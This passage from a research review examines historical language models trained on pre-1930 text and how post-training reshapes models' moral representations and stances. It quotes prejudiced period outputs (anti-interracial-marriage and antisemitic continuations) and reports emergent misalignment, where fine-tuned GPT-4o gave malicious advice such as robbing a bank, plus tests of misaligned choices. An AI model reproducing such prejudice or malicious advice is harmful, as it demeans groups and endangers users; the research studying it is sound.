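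- sex: sex before marriage, same-sex relations and the employment of an openly gay teacher
- public life: the death penalty, euthanasia, women in high political office and police permits for guns

The researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence ending in "is". The model completed it with a one-word judgement and then, in a second step, gave a reason. They repeated this 25 times for each sentence and picked one answer as the model's reference answer, favouring the side that came up most often. The two models gave opposing judgements on 10 of the 12 questions.

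The appendix gives three of Talkie's answers. One was that the death penalty for murder is "justifiable" because no punishment could be too severe for such a dreadful crime. Another was that hitting a misbehaving child is "justifiable" because it keeps the child from doing worse. The third was that marriage between people of different races is "unsuccessful" because racial differences are hostile to harmony in marriage. This answer is probably the furthest from what a current chatbot would write, though "unsuccessful" is as much a prediction about how such marriages turn out as a moral verdict.

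Talkie's verdicts on spanking and euthanasia varied across the 25 attempts, with some for and some against each. People who chatted with Talkie also noticed that it endorsed equality in the abstract but contradicted this when judging particular groups.

The count of 10 disagreements out of 12 also overstates how far the two eras differ on moral questions in general. Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested topics and shortlisted the General Social Survey questions by how much public opinion had moved. Talkie and GPT-5.5 would presumably agree on uncontested questions, such as whether it is wrong to rob a neighbour.

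Apart from the difference in era, GPT-5.5 is far more capable than Talkie, and OpenAI trained it to behave as an assistant. It avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 attempts, so the researchers made it choose between two sides. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from post-training. Levine and colleagues have released a better comparison, a "modern twin" that has Talkie's architecture and training budget but was trained on web text. Yakura and colleagues recommend using the twin but did not use it.

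Talkie's verdicts matched the majority opinion on five of the eight Gallup questions. Random guessing would do at least that well 36% of the time, so this is hardly evidence that Talkie reflects public opinion. The test is also a little unfair, because the polls were taken up to four decades after Talkie's cutoff and opinions may have changed in between.

Yakura and colleagues ran the experiment mainly to study living people. They had 240 people in the United States and Britain chat with one of the two models and predict its verdicts and reasons. Beforehand, participants in both groups believed that people had valued kindness and honesty more a century ago than they do today. Surveys give little support to this belief, which psychologists call the illusion of moral decline. After talking to Talkie, participants lowered their rating of people a century ago from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point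 scale, and the perceived decline disappeared. Among those who talked to GPT-5.5, the rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. The Talkie group knew that they were talking to a model of 1930 and often asked it about women, race and homosexuality, topics on which they could expect to dislike its answers.

### Prejudice in the output

Levine and colleagues warn that Talkie reflects the values of its training texts and can produce offensive output. Luo and colleagues give the same warning about TypewriterLM and plan to add guardrails to future releases. Kocur tried to measure the problem.

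Kocur gave two of the Polish models a period heading about Jews in Galicia, then a province of Austria-Hungary. The smaller model continued with a hostile stereotype of Jewish tavern-keepers and described Jews as unfit for public office. The larger one imitated a demographic report, with invented population figures that contradicted each other. Such text is a likely continuation of a heading like this, so the sample shows that the models learned this kind of writing but doesn't show how readily they produce it.

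For that, Kocur had the larger model continue 2,577 prompts from texts that named no national, ethnic or religious group. About 12% of the continuations (320) mentioned one. Kocur read 32 of these in random order and judged three to be prejudiced, which suggests a rate of about 1% across all continuations. The sample is so small that anything from 0.4% to 3% is plausible. Five current language models also classified a slightly earlier selection of 301 continuations and labeled between 6% and 40% of them prejudiced, depending on the model.

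A rate of 1% doesn't mean that the model has absorbed little prejudice, because much of a newspaper is about births, exhibitions and trade meetings, and a model that continues newspapers will mostly write about those. In the original press, too, prejudice probably tended to appear when a relevant subject came up.

### How well models represent past perspectives

A model could learn the norms of a period and still confuse who held them. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, test for this with 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930, each specifying a context. One asks how the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu might have judged, in 1922, the British official Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. The correct answer, Basu's own, credits Indians. One of the wrong answers comes from a colonial commission of 1882 and credits Macaulay, so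 a model can't identify the right answer merely by recognising old prose.

For models with public parameters, Underwood and colleagues checked whether the right answer had a higher probability than the wrong ones. The table shows percent correct for the base version of Talkie and for its modern twin:

| Type of question | Talkie | Modern twin |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing words or sentences | 39.5 | 18.2 |
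| Writing for a given context | 24.9 | 13.6 |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0 | 34.1 |

Since the two models share an architecture and a training budget, the gap must come from their training text. But much of it may reflect style. Modern models can do worse than chance on the first two types because they assign a higher probability to a wrong answer in modern wording than to a real one from the period. Talkie's 24.9% is also low, since each question has three to seven wrong answers and guessing would score roughly 13 to 25%.

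The order reverses when the models write their own answers. In writing for a given context, the conversational version of Talkie scored 33 and GPT-5.6 scored 72, on a scale where real period answers average 90. GPT-5.4 dropped from 68 to 54 when the researchers attached the wrong contexts to the questions, so it was using the description of the writer. A strong modern model can imitate a Victorian better than Talkie can. This weakens the practical case for historical models, but not the argument about where a norm came from.

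The imitations exaggerate the ways old prose departs from present-day social norms. For example, they make women too pious and have characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have. A researcher who relied on them to study past norms would overestimate how much those norms differed from today's.

Few of the questions are directly about morality. Underwood and colleagues suggest an experiment that would test it directly, by measuring how the probability a model assigns to advice from a 1910 conduct book changes when the prompt names another date, country or genre. They think no model they tested is accurate enough to provide a firm basis for that experiment.

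### Scanning errors, leaks and modern tuning

Nearly all of this text comes from scanned paper. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same computing power, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Kocur tried to correct 20 passages by hand and gave up on nine, mostly because the scanner had mixed neighbouring columns or articles. Misread letters probably only weaken a model, but mixed columns could teach it false associations, for example by joining the language of a murder trial to a notice about a church fair.

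Text from after the cutoff gets into the training data through wrong dates. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An early version of TypewriterLM correctly described the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because its main source gives every volume of a serial the date of the first, and the *Journal of the House of Representatives* began in 1789. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the model card of a later version, the standard GPT-1900 also learned from some text published after 1900.

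Liu had the most trouble dating texts, because old Chinese books in open collections carry no publication dates. In the first attempt, a program dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. It matched the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of 502–557. Even after Liu redated and cleaned the collection, an audit found at least four books from after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924. None of Liu's tests on the finished model revealed this material.

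Tests of memory are not much more reassuring. The conversational versions of Talkie and TypewriterLM recalled fewer than 1% of the events after their cutoffs. But by a strict standard, Talkie recalled only 34.5% of earlier events and TypewriterLM only 6.2%, so a later event could have been in their training text without their recalling it. Luo and colleagues add that later social values would be hard to detect, since this requires eliciting and judging specific responses. Such leaks should mostly make a historical model's norms more modern, though, so they are unlikely to explain why Talkie's answers differed from GPT-5.5's so often.

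Conversational tuning is a bigger problem. Levine and colleagues first trained Talkie to converse using examples drawn from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, fables and similar books, which teach the norms of the period directly. They then used one Claude model to rate its answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this shapes Talkie's behaviour anachronistically, and a smaller version wrote in listicles after the training. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, whose example answers could contain only words from a source passage and a short list of function words, though a Claude model wrote the questions for the first thousand.

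The base version of Talkie is therefore the right one for studying what pretraining alone teaches. Yakura and colleagues contradict themselves about which version they used. In one appendix they refer to the instruction-tuned Talkie that participants interacted with, and in the next they say that the historical model has no instruction tuning.

### Who got into print

Some researchers hope that historical models can stand in for people from the past. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* describes a proposal by the psychologist Michael Varnum and colleagues to use them to study psychology outside a modern context. Yakura and colleagues warn that talking to such a model does not show what people of the period believed. They regard the model as an extension of what people wrote and what archives preserved.

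Publishers were very selective, and so were the libraries that later collected their work. Underwood and colleagues note that published writing mostly reflects the experience of elites, even though they searched for books by women, a formerly enslaved man and publishers in Bombay and Tokyo. In most of this text, servants and farm labourers appear as other people described them. Almost all of TypewriterLM's text comes from one American university's library. About 79% of Kocur's comes through the digital library of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, and 62% of the scanned documents were published in Austria-Hungary, mostly in Kraków and Lwów. Polish readers in Warsaw, which was under Russian rule and censorship, had a different press.

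Reporting bias adds to the distortion. Old books and newspapers, like modern ones, rarely state norms that everyone accepts. Gallup's polls began only in 1935, so researchers have no surveys from earlier periods to check a model against. If the base version of Talkie reliably completes a sentence about interracial marriage with disapproval, that is fair evidence that disapproval was common in print. It is much weaker evidence of what most Americans thought in 1930, and weaker still of the views of couples whose marriages many states prohibited.

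## What later training does to moral representations

Conversational tuning makes Talkie a less reliable guide to the norms of 1930. Nearly every model the public uses has also been post-trained, so a moral direction in such a model could come from either pretraining or post-training. To separate the two, Yu and colleagues compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The models come from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and have 7 to 70 billion parameters.

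### A direction for each foundation

The study starts from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, one-sentence scenes of wrongdoing that Kirgis also used. Yu and colleagues had a chat model write more scenes in the same style until they had over 200 for each of the five original foundations. In one of the new care scenes, a teenager laughs loudly as a stranger fumbles with groceries. Experts reviewed the additions, and 39 participants rated them about as wrong as the originals (3.31 and 3.45 on a five-point scale).

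A sixth set of scenes, showing breaches of convention, served as the control. The care direction for a layer is the average hidden state at the end of the care scenes minus the average for the convention scenes. Both sets show somebody breaking a rule, so the subtraction should remove what cruelty and bad manners have in common. This is the only interpretability study cited in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* that compares moral content with another kind of norm.

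The researchers then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had each labelled with a single moral foundation. Posts about care should score higher on the care direction than comparison posts. A direction that had captured only the chat model's writing style should fail this test, because people wrote the posts.

The comparison posts are a weak point. The paper describes them in one place as posts without the foundation's label and elsewhere as non-moral or "Social Norm" posts. If they are non-moral, a direction could pass the test by detecting moral talk of any kind. The convention scenes would then have served as a control in building the directions but not in testing them.

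### How well the directions separate posts

Suppose a researcher sorts the scores of the care posts from lowest to highest, does the same with an equal number of comparison posts, and pairs lowest with lowest, second lowest with second lowest and so on. The average gap within the pairs is the Wasserstein distance. Hidden states are much larger in some models than in others, so Yu and colleagues divide this distance by the typical spread of scores within a group:

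$$\widetilde W = \frac{1}{s}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|a_{(i)} - b_{(i)}\big|,$$

where $a_{(i)}$ and $b_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th lowest scores in the two groups and $s$ is their pooled standard deviation. If three care posts score 1, 3 and 5 and three comparison posts score 0, 2 and 4, every gap is 1, the standard deviation is 2 and the standardized distance is 0.5. Groups of unequal size need a more general formula, but the idea is the same.

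In the base models, all 35 combinations of model and foundation counted as separable, with distances from 0.16 to 0.71. Authority was the easiest foundation to separate (median distance 0.39) and loyalty the hardest (0.24).

These distances are modest. The weakest combinations only had to exceed an AUC of 0.55. The AUC is the chance that a random post with the label scores higher than a random comparison post, and guessing gives 0.50. The median was 0.61 for authority and 0.56 for loyalty. If the scores follow bell curves, even the largest distance corresponds to an AUC of about 0.69, and the two curves overlap by about 72%. Nguyen and colleagues' classifier reached 0.83 to 0.85 on a similar task, but it learned from tens of thousands of labelled texts, while these directions came from short invented scenes. The models may well therefore hold more information than the directions capture.

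The choice of layer also makes the results look stronger. For each combination, Yu and colleagues report the layer with the largest distance among those where the difference had the expected sign. With dozens of layers to choose from, a random direction could also reach a small distance at some layer, and they give no random-direction baseline for this test. The large distances are probably real, but those near 0.16 are doubtful.

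Outside the best layers, the base models' directions often failed. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, posts with a foundation's label scored below the comparison posts in 33% of cases, averaged over layers and foundations. A direction unrelated to the posts would score them lower about half the time.

The paper also calls the foundations "highly separable", but its own comparisons don't fully support this. Posts about loyalty and posts about authority were only 0.06 to 0.27 apart in all 14 models. In 12 of them, fairness was closer to authority than to care, and sanctity stood apart from the rest. So the predicted division into individualizing and binding foundations didn't appear, as it hadn't in the base models studied in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*. The pairing of care with sanctity found in that study mostly didn't reappear either.

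Yu and colleagues interpret their results as support for separate moral foundations rather than a single dimension of harm. The distances fit a cruder division, in which care and sanctity are each separate and the other three foundations cluster together. Even this division could partly reflect subject matter, since posts about purity and posts about suffering use different words.

### What changed after instruction tuning

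Yu and colleagues measured change by calculating the distance in the tuned version at the layer that had worked best in the base model. They also used a steering test, described below, to measure how strongly each direction could influence the model's answers.

| Model | Change in distance after tuning | Effect of steering after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | care up by 0.35 | more than three times as strong |
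| Llama-3.1-70B | no foundation changed by more than 0.14 | stronger |
| Mistral-7B | sanctity up by 0.25 | about 20 times as strong |
| Qwen2.5-7B | all five down, by 0.09 to 0.34 | a quarter to a half as strong |
| Larger Qwen2.5 models and Qwen3-30B | mostly small decreases | a quarter to a half as strong |

Comparing both versions at the base model's best layer puts the tuned version at a disadvantage. That layer scored highest partly by chance, so some decreases would appear even if tuning had changed nothing. The increases in Llama and Mistral are therefore better evidence of a real change than the decreases in Qwen. Still, the tuned Qwen2.5 models usually had lower or similar peaks when measured at their own best layers. In Liga and colleagues' study, tuning also changed the attention heads of Qwen2.5-7B more than those of any other model, so its decrease is probably more than an artefact.

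The clearest change was in consistency across layers. After tuning, the share of reversals fell from 33% to 4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 25% to 3% in Llama-3.1-70B. In the smaller base model, the loyalty direction had been close to zero in the late layers, and the fairness and sanctity directions had pointed the wrong way near the end. After tuning, the signal was fairly steady across layers. In the other model families, the share of reversals changed much less.

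Yu and colleagues also looked for sparse autoencoder features that lie close to each direction. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest matches were for fairness and loyalty, and in the tuned version they were for care and sanctity. Tuning might explain the difference, but the two autoencoders came from different developers, who trained them on different text and used different rules for choosing active features. Either of these could have changed which foundations matched best.

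These comparisons all use plain text. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) reviews earlier work suggesting that much of what chat tuning adds is concentrated at the special tokens that mark conversation turns. Raw Reddit posts lack these tokens, so the test may miss changes that would appear when the model answers a user.

### Steering the answers

In the steering test, Yu and colleagues added each direction to the model's hidden state while it rated items from a newer version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The added vector was at most 20% as long as a typical hidden state. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, at the best layer, ratings for the matching foundation changed almost in proportion to the amount added. The directions therefore affect the model's answers as well as carrying information.

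The effects were small in some base models. The strongest push moved ratings on the five-point scale by about 0.08 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.28 in the tuned version. In Mistral-7B, it moved them by 0.03 in the base version and 0.52 in the tuned version.

The main result covers only the items for the foundation being steered, so a direction that raised every rating would produce the same result. A second test makes this explanation less likely. Yu and colleagues steered the models from authority towards care, gave them a questionnaire about general values such as tradition and benevolence, and scored each answer relative to the model's average. The scores moved as predicted in 64 of 84 cases. The results were similar for base models (31 of 42) and tuned models (33 of 42), but the base version of Mistral-7B matched the prediction in none of its six cases.

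### Whether the same direction survives

Yu and colleagues built a separate direction for each model, so the base and tuned versions could separate the posts equally well while using different directions. A stricter test is to take a direction from the base model and use it to separate the posts in the tuned one.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, ran this test for two other properties, the truth of a statement and the refusal of harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, a truth probe trained on the base model classified statements in the tuned version about as well as the tuned version's own probe, differing by less than four percentage points on six datasets. The refusal direction did not transfer. Removing the tuned model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction cut them only to 95%.

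The nearest equivalent for moral content is the "evil" direction that Moskvoretskii and colleagues took from pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. Evil directions from the first 100 billion tokens still made the final instruction-tuned model write more evil text. Their effect fell during preference tuning rather than supervised fine-tuning, and later reinforcement learning reduced it only slightly. The impoliteness direction had already weakened during supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from polite example answers.

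This evidence suggests that a model's representation of evil characters persists through tuning much as its representation of truth does. Refusal differs because it is a rule about the model's own conduct, and a base model has had little chance to learn such a rule. No one has yet tested whether the directions for care or loyalty transfer as well in Yu and colleagues' models.

### Instruction data in base models

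Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training selectively rewires moral structure but does not create it. This conclusion assumes that the released base models show what pretraining on ordinary text produces. Olmo 3's base models don't quite meet this condition because their midtraining included instruction data, though *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) notes that this data lacks the special tokens developers use in post-training.

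Such material can change how a model handles moral questions. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories on short moral accounts from the ETHICS dataset. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in another, then had a user disagree. They measured how much more often the model changed the verdict after this disagreement than after a neutral remark. In OLMo-3 7B, the difference rose from 0.24 at the end of the first pretraining stage to 0.59 after 2,000 steps of midtraining. A researcher with only the released base model would have attributed the whole effect to pretraining.

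The pattern doesn't hold for every model. The pretraining text of Apertus 8B also includes instruction-style sources, but the model's tendency to give way stayed low until supervised fine-tuning. K2-Horizon 3.7B already showed the tendency at the first available checkpoint.

Giving way to a user is also different from representing a moral foundation, and the evidence on timing favours Yu and colleagues' conclusion. In the OLMo models, the directions for the foundations and evil formed early in pretraining, long before midtraining, so instruction data is unlikely to have created them. Yu and colleagues examined only the final base versions of their seven models, so the question remains open for those models.

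### Changed judgments over stable representations

A model's moral judgments may change even if tuning leaves a foundation's direction unchanged, because the direction reflects what a text is about, not how the model judges it.

Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, ran 16,135 everyday acts from *Social Chemistry 101* through 23 models. For each moral foundation, they compared the average hidden state for typical right acts, such as care, with the average for typical wrong ones, such as harm. The averages for sanctity and degradation pointed in nearly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of −0.75. But those for care and harm were somewhat similar (0.31), and those for obeying and subverting authority were even more so (0.65). These averages probably reflect subject matter more than approval, since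 helping and hurting people come up in similar situations. Base models, their tuned versions and versions built to detect unsafe content generally showed similar patterns across layers.

Li and colleagues then preference-tuned four models on 251,334 human judgments, which raised the models' accuracy on new moral judgments to between 69% and 78%. They also measured how well the similarities between the models' internal representations of acts matched the similarities between people's judgments of those acts. This correlation started at about 0.05 and hardly changed, so the models learned to match people's answers more often without learning to group acts as people do.

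The result is a little less striking than it sounds, because the correlation was so low at the start that tuning had little human-like structure to disrupt. A flat correlation also can't rule out internal changes unrelated to human judgments. At least one of the four models, gpt-oss-20b, had already gone through safety training, so not every comparison starts from a base model.

Laubrock's experiments suggest how a model's answers can change while its internal representation stays stable. Laubrock compared six base models with their tuned versions on non-moral questions, including whether a statement with or without a negation is true. Linear probes recovered the truth almost perfectly from every model, but several base models gave poor answers, and tuning corrected them. When Laubrock swapped hidden states between the base and tuned versions, the improvement from the middle layers onward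 came from the tokens after the statement, where the model turns what it has read into an answer. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement itself contributed, strongly in one of four models.

Tuning can also make answers worse. When asked whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the tuned models were on average worse than the base models at telling the two apart, although probes still separated the texts well. If moral verdicts work the same way, tuning could make them more or less accurate while barely changing the results of a probe for right and wrong.

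Huang and Cai's results show how much a model's moral behaviour can depend on this later training. They tried to predict which verdicts a finished model would abandon when a user disagreed, after allowing for how it answered without pressure. Predictions from the model's own preference-tuned checkpoint removed 85 to 98% of the remaining error, while those from the base model removed at most 15%. Models that different teams had tuned from the same base abandoned their verdicts on different questions, and using one to predict another removed at most 44% of the error. The base model's hidden states improved some of these predictions, so they held some information that its answers hadn't revealed. The base model was a better predictor for five versions of OLMo-3 7B that had skipped supervised fine-tuning and gone straight to reinforcement learning. It removed 33 to 94% of the error for these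 versions, on a broader measure that also included other kinds of pressure.

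## What later training does to expressed values

A developer who trains a model to write better emails may also change what it says about abortion. Supervised fine-tuning passes on any opinions in the example answers that the model imitates. Preference tuning, also called preference optimization, depends on how the two answers in each pair differ. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, a common form called direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises

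$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{p(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If both answers defend abortion rights and differ only in how well they are written, their shared opinion largely cancels out and the model mostly learns style.

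### Tracking a stance through fine-tuning

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four base models through both stages: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. They fine-tuned the models on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, a synthetic set of everyday instructions with answers.

Their test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion and immigration. One is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each saved checkpoint answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities. If $v_t(s)$ is the average for stance $s$ at checkpoint $t$, the drift magnitude between two checkpoints is

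$$M_s = v_{t'}(s) - v_t(s).$$

Drift time is the fraction of training that passes before the stance comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest value. Suppose neutral answers rise from 30% to 70% over 2,000 training steps and come within the margin of error of 70% at step 200. The drift magnitude is then 0.40 (0.70 − 0.30), and the drift time is 0.10 (200 / 2,000).

On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama's neutral share by 0.38, with a drift time of only 0.09. Training on Alpaca left the neutral share almost unchanged (0.01) and raised support by 0.15. The direction of each change matches the training data, since 72.3% of the WildChat examples related to the test topics were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, so the Llama model probably learned this tendency from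 them.

These figures are an uncertain measure of the distance from the base model. Bhatia and colleagues got answers from the base model by adding "Response:" after the question, and a base model may still wander off the subject. Some of the 0.38 could therefore reflect learning to answer questions at all. The contrast between WildChat and Alpaca is more reliable evidence because both versions started from the same base model.

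### Preference data with and without disagreement

The next stage used two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and three algorithms. Besides DPO, these were PPO, which rewards the model's own answers and penalises it for moving far from its starting point, and SimPO, which needs no reference model and mostly stops pushing once the chosen answer leads by a set margin. Bhatia and colleagues report "minimal to no value drift". These are the changes in support after training on UltraFeedback:

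| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Climate change | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

Some of these changes are not minimal. SimPO's change of 0.18 on immigration is larger than the 0.15 that Alpaca produced during supervised fine-tuning. Most of the added support came from answers that had been neutral, while opposition changed by no more than 0.10 on any topic. The results fit the weaker claim that ordinary preference data seldom reverses a stance but can make a model less neutral.

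Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the data could teach models little about values because chosen and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed in style. So they had another model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supportive answers as chosen, DPO raised the smaller Llama's support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO had no effect. When they marked the opposing answers as chosen, DPO moved the model toward opposition, but opposition did not become its main stance. Weakening PPO's penalty allowed larger changes, so the penalty explains PPO's stability.

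Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the mix of opinions more precisely. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree, and varied how many of the training answers came from each group. They fine-tuned eleven versions of one Llama base model this way. Among the answers that matched either party's majority, the share matching the Democrats ranged from 0 to 99% across the versions. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mix brought all eleven back to about even. DPO on a balanced mix left the shares close to what they had been after the first round.

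These tests used reworded versions of questions the models had seen in training, and the effect on unseen questions was smaller. Still, if the same base model can be trained to give either party's answers, a chatbot's stance on a disputed issue is poor evidence of what its pretraining text favoured.

An informal study by Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar pattern for safety. When the team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, the resulting models scored much like the released ones on tests of ethical dilemmas, unsafe replies and cheating. The team warns that this may not hold for other model families.

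### Whether tuned models return to pretrained behaviour

In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning moved the model towards whatever data came last. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that pretraining also has a lasting pull, which they call elasticity.

Their argument treats a language model as a compression program. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode, so better prediction means shorter files. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most space overall by fitting the largest part of its training text. From this they derive how much the fit to earlier datasets changes when a small new dataset disturbs the model. If $\Delta$ is the change in fit and $|D|$ the size of a dataset, then roughly

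$$|D_{\text{pretraining}}|\,\Delta_{\text{pretraining}} = |D_{\text{tuning}}|\,\Delta_{\text{tuning}}.$$

In Ji and colleagues' derivation, if the pretraining text is 10,000 times larger than the tuning data, the fit to the tuning data changes 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining text. The derivation treats the datasets as one pool, but developers train on them in sequence, which gives the latest text an advantage that the equation leaves out. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data, an assumption that Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation.

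Ji and colleagues tested whether training returns a model to an earlier state more easily than it moves the model to a later one. They fine-tuned three Llama base models, saved three successive checkpoints of each and collected their answers. They then trained later checkpoints on earlier checkpoints' answers, and earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers. Training on the earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from substantial (0.167 against 0.235) to almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721). But the two directions used different texts, so the earlier checkpoints' answers may have been easier to predict.

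In a second experiment, researchers first trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe replies. Models given more of the positive or safe examples were more positive or safer at first, but they declined faster in the second stage and ended up less so. The effect was stronger in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. Some decline was inevitable because the new examples were the opposite of the old ones. The faster decline and its later slowdown are the evidence that the models were returning to their pretrained behavior, but training them on unrelated neutral text would have tested this more directly.

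Later training doesn't always undo earlier training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained models first to act safely and then to be helpful, and on average 84% of the safety gains remained. The helpfulness data did not directly oppose the safety data, which may explain why the result differs from Ji's. Neither study measured moral stances, so both are only indirect evidence about models' views on abortion or immigration.

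### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far outside that task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious replies to unrelated questions (described in Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). This effect, called emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so the model was evidently responding to what the code implied about its author. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats this control as defining the phenomenon.

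Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about subjects including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

One explanation is that the narrow training undoes the effects of post-training, so the model behaves more like the base model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared the probabilities that three versions of a Qwen model assigned to a reply expressing a wish for the power to kill dangerous humans. The probabilities were similar for the base and misaligned versions and much lower for the instruction-tuned version. This would fit Ji's elasticity, but it rests on a single question and answer. Wang and colleagues also got strong misalignment from a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training,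 so the loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation.

They prefer an explanation based on characters. Pretraining text contains many kinds of speaker, and a model can predict bad advice more easily by representing a malicious one. They used a sparse autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The *Persona Subspace* study got a similar result in an instruction-tuned Qwen model, where removing a small set of persona directions from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.

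Low rates of misalignment need careful interpretation. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless aesthetic preferences led to misaligned answers 5.9% of the time, about as often as in some experiments that used insecure code.

### Whether moral knowledge or its use changed

Misaligned models can recover quickly, which suggests that they keep most of their moral knowledge. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice for the same number of steps reduced the score to 0.5%. So few examples about programming or health are very unlikely to have retaught the model that robbery is wrong.

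The models' descriptions of themselves support the same conclusion. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on wrong trivia answers or insecure code. The misaligned models rated themselves as much more harmful than the original models did, and the ratings fell again after corrective training. The models had to distinguish harmful from harmless to rate themselves this consistently, whether or not this counts as self-awareness.

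In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) more directly separated a model's knowledge of facts from its use of them. They trained a Qwen model on increasingly wrong answers to mathematics problems, and misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. The model wrote wrong answers to open questions but still gave the true option more probability in a multiple-choice test. The separation was incomplete, because a probe for truth became worse at telling the trained kind of falsehood from the correct answer.

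Training on insecure code also does some damage beyond making a model speak like a villain. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had chat models answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire while playing 100 different characters. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, the share of its answers at the two ends of the scale rose from 19% to 73%, though its general knowledge did not detectably decline. Training on secure code also raised the share, to 48%, so much of the change was a side effect of fine-tuning on code. The model had become worse at giving different characters moderate views, which is a loss of nuance rather than of the ability to tell right from wrong.

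A more direct test would measure a probe's accuracy on moral minimal pairs in the same model before the harmful training, after it, and after recovery. If accuracy stayed at 90% while the model's replies became malicious and then returned to normal, the training would have changed only how the model used its moral knowledge.

### Changing the pretraining text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, approached the question from the other end by changing what a model reads before any post-training. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One version had most such text filtered out. Two others received synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave either well or badly. The test describes a situation, such as an AI designing its successor, and offers a safe and a misaligned action.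 The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned one:

| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the synthetic documents | Situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

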